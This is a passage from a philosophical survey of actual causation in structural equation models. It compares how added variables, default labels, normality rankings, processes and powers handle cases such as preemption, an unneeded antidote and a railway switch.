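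McDonald concedes that this is not ideal, because a theory checked in this way has less power to correct intuitions. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can claim that the model lacks a variable. McDonald answers that they must then produce the variable. How hard that is depends on what counts as an event. If almost any combination of conditions counts, a partial mediator will be easy to find. For example, someone who thinks that neither of two simultaneous throws causes the shattering could start by proposing O.

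### Neutralized poison and a rock that hits alone

The requirement that variables represent distinct events should help here, but it may also rule out N, as it may rule out the variables for the arrest and the cancelled signal. "The poison is neutralized" is incompatible in meaning with "there is no poison." The problem is clearer under James Woodward's related condition, which requires that one be able to set each variable to any of its values without non-causally forcing another variable to take a particular value. McDonald notes in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that any model that meets Woodward's condition also has distinct variables.

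A defender of N can answer that X = 1 means that Assassin adds no poison, which leaves open whether someone else does. Assassin could hold back while the antidote neutralizes another person's poison, so the two events are compatible. The trouble is that the same story has a more detailed model, constructed here as an illustration, in which this answer fails. Let P be 1 if there is poison in the coffee and A be 1 if there is antidote in it:

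X = 1, Y = 1, P := 1 − X, A := Y, Z := max(1 − P, A)

P and A fully mediate, so a modeller may include them. But N = 1 requires P = 1 by definition, so a model with all three variables would not count as accurate, and Evident Mediation does not require N. Without N, the antidote passes the permissive path test again, because if we set P to 1, Victim's survival depends on the antidote and nothing on the path from Y to Z changes. McDonald's analysis counts an event as a cause if it passes in at least one apt model, so the unneeded antidote would count as a cause.

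To avoid this result, a defender must describe the neutralization without mentioning poison. Halpern says the variable records a chemical reaction. If that reaction leaves a particular compound in the coffee, N can record whether the compound forms. The compound could in principle form in another way, so N = 1 no longer implies P = 1 by definition, and the defender can add N to the detailed model.

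The variable O is 1 if Billy's rock is the only one to hit. O = 1 is compatible with Suzy's throwing, because she might miss. O also partially mediates, since the equation Z := max(X, O) still contains X. On McDonald's broad view of events, Billy's rock hitting alone seems to be an event, so Evident Mediation requires a variable for it, and Billy's throw then fails every test.

McDonald's analysis can avoid this problem, because Suzy's rock could also have been the only one to hit. Let U := min(X, 1 − Y) represent whether it was the only one. The table shows which throws pass the permissive path test that McDonald uses.

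| Variables added to the window model | Equation for Z | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | max(X, Y) | yes | yes |
| O | max(X, O) | yes | no |
| U | max(Y, U) | no | yes |
| O and U | max(O, U, min(X, Y)) | yes | yes |

Only one rock can be the only one to hit, so O and U are not distinct and an apt model cannot contain both. A model with U is then as good as a model with O, and Billy's throw passes in the model with U. A throw needs to pass in only one apt model to be a cause, so both throws are causes. Both still pass if we relax the distinctness requirement and include both variables.

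The same move does not turn the antidote back into a cause. The counterpart of U in the coffee story is a variable for whether the coffee is free of both poison and antidote. For the antidote to count as a cause, Victim would have to die if neither Assassin nor Bodyguard added anything but the coffee still contained at least one of the two substances. Whether Victim would die depends on which substances were in the coffee, so the required equation is not true of the story. In the window story, the matching supposition can naturally be read as Suzy throwing alone and missing, which leaves the window whole.

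This solution depends on counting an event as a cause even if it passes the test in only one apt model. Hall required a cause to pass in every apt model. Under his requirement, if models must include either O or U, neither throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

One could instead deny that hitting alone is an event. Blanchard and Schaffer's demand for intrinsic features would exclude O, since whether a rock hits alone depends on other rocks. But it would also exclude ordinary variables for hits, since hitting a window is a relation between a rock and a window. McDonald thinks the demand is too strong. Suppose Xanthippe did not love Socrates but valued being married. Becoming a widow could make her sad, although it is not an intrinsic change in her. McDonald considers a weaker rule that would exclude only purely extrinsic or gerrymandered properties.

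A rule of that kind might separate O from N, because the reaction in the coffee produces something that neither the poison nor the antidote would produce alone, whereas hitting alone is just one hit and the absence of another. This difference does not involve norms, but it goes beyond patterns of dependence because it relies on a view about which combinations of conditions amount to a single event. It also does not help with Hall's network of neurons, where cancelling a signal produces nothing.

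### Verdicts that change with each new variable

Even with a rule for when to add a variable, the next addition might reverse the verdict. Halpern shows that under the 2005 definition the verdict can alternate indefinitely as variables are added, even though each new model keeps all the dependences of the previous one.

Halpern's example begins with two events, A and B, that both occur and do not depend on each other, so A is not a cause of B. The next model adds a variable X₁, whose actual value is 1, and the equation B := max(A, X₁). When X₁ is 1, B occurs whether or not A occurs, just as before. But if we set X₁ to 0, B depends on A, so A is a cause of B in this model.

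Halpern then adds Y₁ := X₁ and changes the equation for B. B now fails if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, and also if A is 1 but X₁ and Y₁ differ. To make B fail without A, a witness has to set both X₁ and Y₁ to 0. Clause (b) of the definition requires B to occur with A even if only some of those settings apply. If only Y₁ is set to 0, X₁ keeps its value of 1, so the two differ and B fails. A is therefore no longer a cause. Adding X₂ makes A a cause again, adding Y₂ reverses the verdict, and the construction can continue forever.

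The verdict on the antidote can change in the same way when we add more natural variables. In a model with only the antidote and survival, neither depends on the other, and the antidote is not a cause. It becomes one when we add Assassin and stops being one when we add the neutralization variable N. If we then add a second potential assassin, whose poison the same antidote would neutralize, the antidote becomes a cause again. It stops being one when we add a second neutralization variable.

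Evident Mediation would stop both sequences, because each model that gives the unwanted verdict lacks a partial mediator. The missing mediator is Y₁ or one of its successors in Halpern's example, and a neutralization variable in the coffee story. If those variables represent real events, the models without them are not apt.

Halpern's own answer uses normality. Under the normality account described earlier, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Halpern proves that a single event that is not a cause cannot become one when we add variables, provided that two further conditions hold:

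- The larger model keeps the dependences of the smaller one, and also its judgments about which settings of the old variables are at least as normal as the actual situation.
- No situation in which an added variable departs from the value its equation gives it is at least as normal as the actual situation.

The proof works because any new witness must give some added variable a value that departs from its equation, since otherwise it would already have been a witness in the smaller model. The second condition makes such a witness too abnormal to count. Adding variables can therefore make a single event stop being a cause, but it cannot make a single event that is not a cause become one. A combination of several events can become a cause, but it cannot be a cause, stop being one and then become one again.

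Halpern admits that the second condition is strong. Witnesses often depart from what the equations imply in the actual circumstances. For example, when two children's rocks hit together, the witness for either throw is a situation in which neither child throws, which is not especially abnormal. In effect, the condition requires that what actually happened was normal with respect to the added variables. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, because we tend not to mention variables that take their expected values. If a story mentions no other assassins, for instance, their absence is normal.

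But some changes in verdict from "not a cause" to "cause" are improvements. In the model with only Suzy's throw and the shattering, her throw is not a cause. It becomes one when we add Billy as her backup, and the witness is a situation in which neither child throws. Under Billy's equation, he throws if Suzy does not, so the witness violates that equation. If Halpern's second condition held here, Suzy's throw could never become a cause. A general guarantee against such changes would therefore rule out one of the corrections McDonald counts in favour of Evident Mediation.

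### Verdicts that survive the removal of variables

Gallow considers which variables a model can do without. He requires a theory to be model-invariant, meaning that any two correct models containing a pair of events must yield the same verdict on whether one caused the other. The practical advantage is that checking one correct model containing both events is enough to determine whether one caused the other. If causation instead requires an event to pass the theory's test in at least one apt model, we have to check every apt model to show that the event is not a cause, and if it requires the event to pass in all of them, we have to check every one to show that it is.

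The requirement has little content without an account of which models are correct. Gallow assumes that a correct model remains correct when we remove an inessential variable. An independent variable is inessential if we can replace it with its actual value and every remaining equation can still produce all the values of the variable it determines. Suppose neuron E fires if A fires and C does not, so E := A(1 − C). If C is dormant, we can drop it and write E := A. If C fires, dropping it would leave E at 0 whatever A does, which wrongly implies that E does not depend on A.

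A dependent variable is inessential if it depends on only one variable, directly affects at most one, and provides the only direct link between them. The remaining equations must again be able to produce every value. N depends on both the poison and the antidote, so Gallow's rules do not allow a modeller to remove it. McDonald observes that the rules do not cover a model that lacked N from the beginning, and thinks such a model should be just as unsuitable as one from which N was removed, because the only difference is where the modeller starts.

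Gallow's rules have a surprising consequence for early preemption. Let R be 1 if Billy is ready to act as a backup, X be 1 if Suzy throws, H be 1 if her rock hits, Y be 1 if Billy throws, and Z be 1 if the window shatters:

R = 1, X = 1, H := X, Y := R(1 − X), Z := max(H, Y)

Gallow gives a network of neurons with the same equations and removes variables in two steps. R is inessential, and replacing it with 1 gives Y := 1 − X. Now Y depends only on X and affects only Z, and X has no direct link to Z because H lies between them. Removing Y leaves:

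X = 1, H := X, Z := max(1 − X, H)

Gallow uses this result to show that no model-invariant theory can rely on holding the backup fixed. The reduced model is also the same as the one for the boulder: F = 1, D := F, L := max(1 − F, D). Suzy's throw matches the boulder's fall, her rock's hitting matches the hiker's ducking, and the shattering matches the hiker's survival. If removing R and Y preserves the verdict, any test that uses only the equations and actual values must treat the throw and the fall alike. Gallow's theory avoids this by also using default values.

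Evident Mediation does not require a model to include Billy's throw (Y), though a supporter of extra variables will want to keep it. Once the model contains H, adding Y removes X from the equation for Z, so Y fully mediates and a modeller may omit it. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause on McDonald's analysis, because the analysis requires only one apt model and the model with Y is also apt.

The same reasoning causes trouble for the boulder case. Hitchcock found that the boulder's fall becomes a cause of survival if we add a variable M for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. With M := F and L := max(1 − M, D), M fully mediates between the fall and survival, so Evident Mediation neither requires M nor forbids it. If the model with M is apt, McDonald's analysis implies that the fall caused the hiker to survive. Adding a variable for whether ducking averts a blow does not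 change that verdict.

McDonald suspects that an apt model needs only accuracy and Evident Mediation, and that these will probably make a separate Stability requirement unnecessary. The boulder case suggests otherwise, since adding a full mediator overturns the verdict. Halpern's second normality condition would prevent this change, because in the witness the boulder is near the hiker's head without having fallen. But the condition would also prevent Suzy's throw from becoming a cause when we add Billy. So to keep the usual verdict on the boulder, McDonald seems to need a rule about which possibilities count, like the one Hitchcock used to exclude M.

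### Possibilities that a model takes for granted

McDonald's more recent work treats such choices as part of causation itself. *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* argues that even the agreed conditions on variables apply only relative to a range of background possibilities, which McDonald calls a modal profile.

In one example, a switch turns on one lamp when it is up and another when it is down, because a single piece of copper wire can close only one circuit at a time. If we hold that wiring fixed, the lamps cannot both be on, so a model should represent them with one variable. If there could have been a second piece of wire, both lamps could be on, and the model needs two variables.

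The truth of an equation can also depend on the background. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. If we hold the factory's products fixed, she would peck at any red chip, because every red chip there is scarlet. But if the chip could have been any colour, this is false, because she would not peck at a crimson one.

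McDonald concludes that causation is relative to a modal profile. The chip's being red caused Alice to peck relative to what the factory makes, but not relative to everything physically possible. McDonald regards this as a form of realism because, once we settle on a profile, what causes what is not up to us. The drawback is that no causal structure is uniquely correct.

McDonald notes that if there can be only one train in the railway switch story, the two tracks need a single variable and the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival. If there could have been more trains, the tracks can have separate variables and the flip is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the isomorphic story in which Assassin and Backup share one vial of poison. Assassin's act is not a cause of the death if we hold the number of vials fixed, but it is a cause if we let that number vary. To reach the usual verdicts,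 that Assassin's act is a cause and the flip is not, people would have to hold the number of trains fixed while allowing for a second vial.

Relativism permits this combination but does not predict it. McDonald expects everyday causal claims to favour profiles constrained only by facts that commonly hold, because claims that rely on such profiles remain reliable in new surroundings. That would explain why it seems misleading to say that Alice pecked because the chip was red. But the number of trains and the number of vials are both particular facts about one occasion, so it does not explain why the first seems more fixed than the second.

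McDonald allows that practical interests influence which profile we attend to but denies that they determine what causes what within it. Someone who adds default labels to a model could similarly say that people's interests may influence which labels they choose, but that once the labels are in place, what causes what is no longer up to them.

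## Adding default labels, normality rankings or processes instead of variables

Another way to separate isomorphic stories is to keep the variables and add information about their values. The simplest addition is a label that marks each value as default or deviant. Two labelled models are isomorphic only if a one-to-one matching of their variables and values preserves the labels as well as the equations and actual values.

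The rocks and the unneeded antidote share the model X = 1, Y = 1, Z := max(X, Y). Natural labels for the actual values are:

| | X = 1 | Y = 1 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window | Suzy throws: deviant | Billy throws: deviant | It shatters: deviant |
| The coffee | No poison: default | Antidote: deviant | Victim survives: default |

The default and deviant labels don't all agree however we match the variables in the two stories, because both independent variables have deviant actual values in the window story and only one does in the coffee story. A test that uses the labels can therefore count Billy's throw as a cause but not the antidote. Three accounts do this in different ways.

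### Hitchcock's self-contained networks

For Hitchcock, a default value is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes. Some states persist unless something disturbs them, and we learn which ones from science or common sense. Defaults are often absences, but the normal working of a process such as digestion is also a default because it continues by itself. Defaults can also depend on the starting state, so Victim's default is to stay alive, while Lazarus's default, before Jesus raises him, is to stay dead.

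The account uses these labels to decide when the but-for test is reliable. The network connecting X to Y contains X, Y and every variable on a path between them. It is self-contained if each variable that depends on others in the network takes a default value whenever all of those others do, with variables outside the network at their actual values. Hitchcock's rule is:

If the network connecting X to Y is self-contained, X = x is a cause of Y = y exactly when Y has but-for dependence on X.

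The idea is that deviant values need explaining and that default values cannot produce them. The rule gives no verdict when a network is not self-contained, because something outside the network or missing from the model may be hiding or creating dependence. If such a network also lacks but-for dependence, Hitchcock suggests using the path tests or a Halpern–Pearl definition.

The unneeded antidote and Victim's survival form a self-contained network, because without the antidote Victim still lives, which is the default. Survival does not depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. In the case of the two rocks, Billy's throw and the shattering do not form a self-contained network, because if Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the window, which is deviant. The permissive path test can then count Billy's throw as a cause.

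The rule also distinguishes the antidote that prompts a poisoning from Suzy's throw with Billy as backup. Without the antidote, there is no poison and Victim lives. Everything in the network then takes its default value, so the network is self-contained, and survival does not depend on the antidote. Without Suzy's throw, Billy throws, which is deviant, so that network is not self-contained and the path tests apply to her throw.

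Checking whether the network is self-contained also gives a stable verdict on the boulder. Adding a variable for whether the boulder is near the hiker's head made the boulder's fall pass the strict path test. But if the boulder does not fall, it is not near the hiker's head, the hiker does not duck, and the hiker lives. The network is self-contained with or without the extra variable, and the fall is not a cause.

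Hitchcock raises a problem case for his own account, in which Bodyguard and an assistant each add enough antidote to neutralize the poison in Victim's coffee. If Bodyguard adds none, the assistant's antidote still saves Victim, and survival is the default. The network connecting Bodyguard's antidote to survival is therefore self-contained, and survival has no but-for dependence on that antidote. The same holds for the assistant's. On this account, neither antidote is a cause of survival, although there was poison and something neutralized it.

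Hitchcock replies, as he does about the antidote that prompts a poisoning, that intuitions should be divided where the rule and the path tests conflict. If one antidote goes into the coffee first, including variables for the coffee's state after each addition lets the rule count only that antidote as a cause. But this does not help if the two antidotes go in together and each neutralizes part of the poison. The rule treats survival as needing no cause whenever the person would have survived anyway, even if the threat was real.

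### Hall's reductions

In the last part of the 2007 paper, Hall uses the same distinction to simplify the situation before testing for dependence. He starts with the actual values of the independent variables, resets some of the deviant ones to their defaults, and solves the equations. The result is a reduction of the actual situation if every variable has either its actual or its default value. An event is a cause if the effect has but-for dependence on it in some reduction where both still occur. The actual situation is a reduction of itself, so every but-for cause is a cause on this theory.

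In the window story, resetting Suzy's throw to its default leaves Billy's rock to shatter the window alone, so Billy's throw is a cause. In the coffee story, survival would depend on the antidote only if there were poison. Poison is a deviant value that did not occur, and a reduction can remove deviant values but not add them, so the unneeded antidote is not a cause. For the same reason, the patrol on a night without a thief is not a cause.

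Hall's test also handles the case of two antidotes against real poison. If we reset the assistant's antidote, Victim's survival depends on Bodyguard's antidote, so each antidote is a cause.

For early preemption, the model needs an independent variable for the backup. With only S = 1, B := 1 − S and W := max(S, B), Suzy's throw is the only independent variable, so we can't reset anything else. We can add a variable R, which is 1 if Billy is ready to step in, and set B := R(1 − S). If readiness is deviant, we can reset R to 0. Billy still does not throw and the window still shatters, but the shattering now depends on Suzy's throw.

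Adding a similar variable does not make the antidote a cause of Victim's survival when the antidote prompts the poisoning. Let R be 1 if Assassin is disposed to add poison once the antidote is in, and 0 otherwise. If we reset R to 0, nobody adds poison, so Victim survives with or without the antidote.

### Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking

Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole situations, which they call worlds, rather than only labelling values. A world assigns a value to each variable in the model, and it may violate the equations. The ranking specifies which worlds are at least as normal as which others. Two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. The ranking determines whether a witness meets the requirement, described earlier, of being at least as normal as the actual world.

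One world is more normal than another if it has more typical values for some variables and less typical values for none. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are usually incomparable. The witness for Billy's throw is a world where neither child throws, which is more normal than the actual world. The witness for the unneeded antidote is incomparable with the actual world, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

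Halpern's first version, from 2008, ranked every world by a number, so any two worlds could be compared. Nappo illustrates it with a ranking that depends on how many substances someone puts in the drink, and reports that this ranking excludes the antidote as a cause. But the actual world and the witness each contain one added substance, the antidote and the poison respectively. They have equal rank, so the witness is allowed and the antidote is a cause. Without incomparable worlds, we can exclude the antidote only by ranking the actual world as more normal than the witness, an ordering that Halpern and Hitchcock find unnatural.

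Simple labels also give the wrong result for the antidote that prompts a poisoning. If adding antidote and adding poison are both atypical, the witness, which has poison but no antidote, is more normal than the actual world, which has both. The antidote would then be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the ways in which the poisoning might depend on the antidote. The most typical is that nobody adds poison, whether or not the antidote is there. It is less typical that someone adds poison only if the antidote is there, and least typical that someone adds it regardless. The witness fits only the last of these, so it is less typical than the actual world in this respect, but more typical in having no antidote. This makes the two worlds incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause.

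This departs from their working assumption that variables typically obey their equations. They show how to keep that assumption by adding a variable for the poisoner's intentions, which can be benign, deceitful or murderous. A poisoning without antidote then requires either murderous intent or a violation of the equation for poisoning. They conjecture that such a variable can always replace this part of a ranking, but do not guarantee that it will correspond to anything in the story.

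The following table applies the three accounts to the main cases.

| Candidate cause | Hitchcock's rule | Hall's test | Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy's throw, when both rocks hit together | no verdict; yes on the permissive path test | yes | yes |
| The unneeded antidote | no | no | no |
| Suzy's throw, with Billy as backup | no verdict; yes on both path tests | yes, with a source for the backup | yes |
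| The antidote that prompts a poisoning | no | no | no, if the ranking covers intentions |
| Either of two antidotes against real poison | no | yes | yes |

### Why labels alone do not separate the switch from the poisoner

The railway switch and the poisoner with a backup share the model F = 1, L := F, R := 1 − F, T := max(L, R). Flipping a switch and poisoning coffee are both temporary actions, so both seem deviant. The train's presence on a track, the poison's presence in the coffee, the train's arrival and the victim's death also seem deviant. With these labels, the two models remain isomorphic, so any test that uses only equations, actual values and labels must give the flip and the poisoning the same verdict.

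Default labels can still match even if one denies that a train's arrival is deviant, on the grounds that trains usually arrive. The pump and the valve described earlier have the same equations and the same outcome, a full bath, and their labels also match if someone turns the valve and someone starts the pump.

Separating the stories requires information about why the alternative would have worked. Let S be 1 if Backup is ready to poison the coffee, or if the right track is usable:

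F = 1, S = 1, L := F, R := S(1 − F), T := max(L, R)

The equations still match, but the labels now plausibly differ. Readiness to commit murder is deviant, while a usable track is the default. Hall's test lets us reset Backup's readiness to 0, and the death then depends on Assassin. We cannot reset the track to unusable, because that would replace a default value with a deviant one. With the track usable, the train arrives whether or not the engineer flips the switch, so the flip is not a cause.

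The normality ranking gives the same verdicts. A world without either poisoner is more normal than the actual one, so it can serve as a witness for Assassin. The witness for the flip is less normal in one respect, because it has an unusable track, but may be more normal in another, because the engineer leaves the switch alone. Without S, we must specify directly in the ranking that it is less normal for a train not to take the right track when the switch points there than for a backup poisoner not to act.

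The same addition also works for the version with a single vial. If B is 1 when the vial contains poison or a train approaches, the equations become L := BF and R := SB(1 − F), and the labels on S still differ.

S does not help Hitchcock's rule. If the switch is not flipped, the train takes the right track, and if Assassin holds back, Backup poisons the coffee. Both events are deviant, so neither network is self-contained. The rule therefore gives no verdict in either story, and the strict path test then counts both the flip and Assassin's poisoning as causes.

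The two-pump case is harder for the other accounts. A controller would have started the second pump if the first had not run. A working controller is as normal as a usable track, and it stays in working order unless something breaks it. If its readiness is therefore a default, Hall's test cannot reset it, and the first pump does not count as a cause of the bath's filling. The normality ranking gives the same result, because the controller fails in the witness. Yet the pump that filled the bath seems to be a cause. Calling the backup atypical because most baths have no second pump does not resolve the problem, since many railway lines have no second track either and that does not make the flip a cause.

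The correct verdict on the poisoning depends on treating Backup as abnormal, although an ordinary safety device can play the same role. The labels distinguish the switch from a murderer more easily than they distinguish it from a pump.

### Which norms count

Halpern and Hitchcock's notion of normality covers statistical frequency, moral rules, laws, institutional policies and the proper working of machines and organs. They grant that these differ, but think people often substitute one for another. Hitchcock's earlier notion is narrower, since it concerns what happens without interference.

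The broad notion allows several answers when norms conflict. In an example of Nappo's, a switch sends a train onto a blocked mountain track at random. Engineers remove the block just in time, and the train arrives. Removing blocks may be rare, but it is part of their job. Suppose they also do it routinely, as a precaution. Their action still seems to have prevented an accident on the day the track was really blocked. But if acting is typical for them, the witness in which they do nothing is less normal than the actual world, so their action is not a cause.

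McDonald's example of a bodyguard who compulsively adds antidote to Victim's coffee every morning raises the same problem. Suppose the coffee is poisoned one morning. The only witness for the antidote as a cause is a world in which Bodyguard breaks this habit. If the normality ranking follows the habit, the antidote does not count as a cause of Victim's survival, even though Victim would have died without it. This verdict is much harder to accept than a mistaken one about overdetermination.

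Halpern and Hitchcock answer an objection of this kind from an anonymous referee. A dam holds after unusually heavy rain, and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding seems not to count as a cause of the town's escape. They reply that what is typical for a dam can depend on the rain, and that a dam breaking in such weather would not be atypical. This reply may work for the dam, but the bodyguard's habit does not become less typical when someone poisons the coffee. A defender would have to say that adding antidote is unusual for people in general and that this norm takes priority over the bodyguard's own habit.

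The objection arises from requiring every witness to be at least as normal as the actual world, so it does not affect all default accounts equally. Hall's test counts every but-for cause as a cause, so the engineers and the bodyguard count as causes whatever is normal for them. Hitchcock's rule never rejects a but-for cause, though it may give no verdict.

In another of Nappo's cases, neither position of the switch is more normal than the other. The switch again chooses a track at random, but this time the sea track is blocked and the train takes the clear mountain track. The fact that the switch points towards the mountains still seems to be a cause of the train's arrival. The account gives this verdict if we rank the two positions as equally normal. Nappo objects that our only reason to do so is to get the verdict, and that trains normally arrive. But the random choice is a reason to rank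 the positions equally. And because Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically obey their equations, it is not atypical for a train to be stopped by a blocked track.

In Nappo's most direct counterexample, Suzy throws a ball towards Billy, and his dog catches it just before it would have hit a transparent partition. The dog seems to have stopped the ball from reaching Billy, but the partition does not. In a model with variables only for the catch, the partition's being up and Billy's receiving the ball, the catch and the partition both count as causes of Billy's not receiving it. A normality ranking does not help, because a field with no partition and no leaping dog is more normal than the actual one.

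Nappo claims that adding variables does not help either. It does, however. Let C be 1 if the dog catches the ball, U be 1 if the partition is up, H be 1 if the ball hits the partition, and Z be 1 if Billy does not receive it:

C = 1, U = 1, H := U(1 − C), Z := max(C, H)

This is the model for Suzy's early rock and Billy's late one, so the partition fails clause (b) of the 2005 definition, as Billy's throw does. The case shows that a default account still needs enough variables, but it doesn't show that the account gives the wrong verdict once it has them.

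### Objectivity and the freedom to fit verdicts

According to Nappo, Blanchard and Schaffer compare default-relativity to "a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism. They suspect that the effects of normality on causal judgment come from general biases in thinking, like those that affect judgments of probability. Nobody adds default values to probability theory to accommodate those biases. Nappo also says that modellers often have to work backwards from the verdict they want to a normality ranking.

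In Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of omissions, a neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause of their death exactly when watering them is at least as normal as not watering them. The ranking can also make the omission a weaker cause than the hot weather, because Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by how normal their best witnesses are. Four conflicting views of omissions therefore fit the same equations under different rankings. This is useful for describing disagreement, but the equations and the definition together predict very little until someone fixes the ranking.

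They answer that people can give reasons for a ranking. For example, a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the norms behind the claim. They also use rankings outside the isomorphic pairs. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and the two are interchangeable in the equation. People name the match because a world without oxygen is very abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that is normally free of oxygen, people may also name the oxygen, and here the ranking changes for a reason independent of the verdict.

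Such reasons must be independent of causal judgment. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a rule against taking pens can help identify a cause, because we can tell whether someone broke it without knowing who caused the shortage. A rule against causing problems could not help in this way, because we would need to know who caused the problem to tell who broke the rule. Hitchcock's definition of a default raises a related worry, since it refers to what happens without intervening causes. A defender can reply that we may know how a system behaves when undisturbed before we know what caused a particular outcome. Hitchcock similarly says that counterfactual dependence may itself be a causal notion without being the same notion as actual causation.

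Defaults still leave actual causation less objective than some want, because they can depend on human concerns. Hitchcock points out that common sense treats staying alive as the default, but a physiologist might treat death as the default because the body must work constantly to stay alive. If death is the default, the network connecting the unneeded antidote to survival is no longer self-contained, since Victim lives without the antidote. Hitchcock's rule then gives no verdict, and the antidote is a cause under the permissive path test.

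Hitchcock accepts this kind of relativity, both alone and with Halpern. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the equations describe an objective causal structure, from which we can work out what would happen under different interventions. In their view, actual causation is a more specialized notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that its purpose is to identify good targets for corrective action, which would make it reasonable for norms to affect it. Mill, Lewis and Hall object to using salience to pick out one factor as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that both sides recognize an objective structure and a pragmatic selection, and disagree only about which of the two actual causation belongs to.

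This reply works better for pens and unwatered flowers than for neurons. In Hall's diagrams, a neuron stays dormant unless something stimulates it, and that is as objective as the equations. A defender who uses only defaults of this kind can distinguish the cases of the guard with no threat and the two rocks without appealing to human interests. But this narrow notion of a default helps little with the switch case, because a usable track and a standing backup can both persist undisturbed. Under a broader notion, the murderer can count as abnormal, but that notion has the conflicts and freedom that critics complain about.

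### Processes and powers

Gallow's theory uses labels and requires, roughly, that a cause transmit deviant behaviour to its effect through the steps between them. Suzy's throw makes her rock hit the window, and the hit shatters it, so every step is deviant. The boulder's fall makes the hiker duck, but the hiker's survival is a default. The labels therefore distinguish the two stories even after Gallow's rules for removing variables have given them the same equations. But since the theory uses equations and labels, it too must treat the switch and the poisoner alike if their labelled models match.

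Other theories appeal to physical processes. Phil Dowe links causation to processes that carry conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, and treats prevention as interference with a process that would otherwise have produced the outcome. Both rocks deliver momentum to the window. The unneeded antidote prevents nothing because there is no poison for it to interfere with. This account adds information to the bare model about which processes occurred and interacted, and does not need norms.

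When an antidote prompts the poisoning it then neutralizes, whether it counts as preventing Victim's death depends on what "otherwise" means. If the poison had been present but the antidote had not reacted with it, Victim would have died, which suggests prevention. If there had been no antidote, there would have been no poison and nothing to prevent. The physical process is the same on both readings, so we can't choose between them from the process alone.

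Adding processes doesn't settle the railway case either. The switch pushes the wheels to one side, exchanging momentum with the train. If such an interaction is enough for causation, the flip is a cause of the arrival. Requiring the cause to supply the energy for the outcome would exclude too much. Assassin supplies very little of that energy by tipping a vial, and someone who opens a tap seems to cause a bath to fill, though the water pressure supplies the energy.

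Eric Hiddleston introduced the unneeded antidote as a counterexample and used it to support a theory of causal powers. On this theory, poison has a power to kill, and antidote has a power to stop the poison from killing. A rock has a power to break windows, whatever other rocks do. The equation max(X, Y) describes both pairs. Assigning powers adds a distinction missing from the equation, between a Y that produces the outcome and a Y that only blocks something that would have prevented it.

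Powers also describe the switch naturally, since they fit the distinction between producing and enabling used in the logic-program account of the railway. But it is hard to say what makes something a producer without relying on the causal verdict. The switch position and Assassin's action have the same place in the equations, so a theory of powers must explain why tipping a vial produces a death and turning a valve does not.

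### Removing information about the effect

Many counterfactual accounts test whether an event is a cause by supposing it absent while holding something else fixed. Andreas and Günther object in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that this often requires combinations that the causal laws rule out. In early preemption, for example, one supposes that Suzy did not throw and that Billy's rock still failed to reach the window. They ask why this is any less far-fetched than a boulder approaching the hiker without having fallen, a possibility Hitchcock refused to consider.

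Stephen Yablo asks whether the effect depends on the candidate cause when certain actual facts are held fixed, and he tries to restrict which facts may be chosen. The chosen facts must pass a test that compares what the effect then needs with what it would have needed without the cause, and they must be more natural than any alternatives that fail the test. This adds a ranking by naturalness, which, like a normality ranking, needs a justification besides the verdicts.

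The core idea of their earlier *Actual Causation* is to keep all the equations but leave out some of the actual values, until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurs. A candidate is a cause if both it and the effect actually occurred and, in some such incomplete model, adding the candidate settles that the effect occurs. Their approach does not involve supposing that the cause is absent.

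In the case with two rocks, suppose we leave out the information that Suzy and Billy threw. The equation alone doesn't determine whether the window shatters, but adding Billy's throw implies that it does. Billy's throw is therefore a cause, and so is Suzy's. In the case where Billy is only a ready backup, suppose we leave out the information that Suzy threw and that Billy was ready. Adding Suzy's throw back again implies that the window shatters.

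In the short circuits, the equations guarantee the outcome even if we forget every value. If Assassin adds poison only when the antidote is there, no incomplete model leaves Victim's survival open, so the antidote is not a cause. The boulder's fall is not a cause for the same reason. The railway switch is also not a cause in a model with a variable for the approaching train. To leave the arrival open, we must forget whether a train is coming, and the position of the switch does not determine that.

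These results depend on which variables the model contains. In the small model of Suzy and her backup, where B := 1 − S, the equations guarantee that the window shatters, so her throw also fails the test for causation. It passes only after we add a variable for Billy's readiness. If we add a variable for whether the right track is usable, the core idea makes the flip a cause. We can then keep what we know about the train and drop what we know about the switch and the right track, and adding the flip guarantees that the train arrives.

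Removing information is a new way to use a model that adds nothing to it. If two models are isomorphic, so are the incomplete models that result from forgetting corresponding values. In the unneeded antidote case, we can forget both the absence of poison and the antidote, and adding the antidote back guarantees that Victim survives. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under the core idea, just as Billy's throw is a cause of the shattering.
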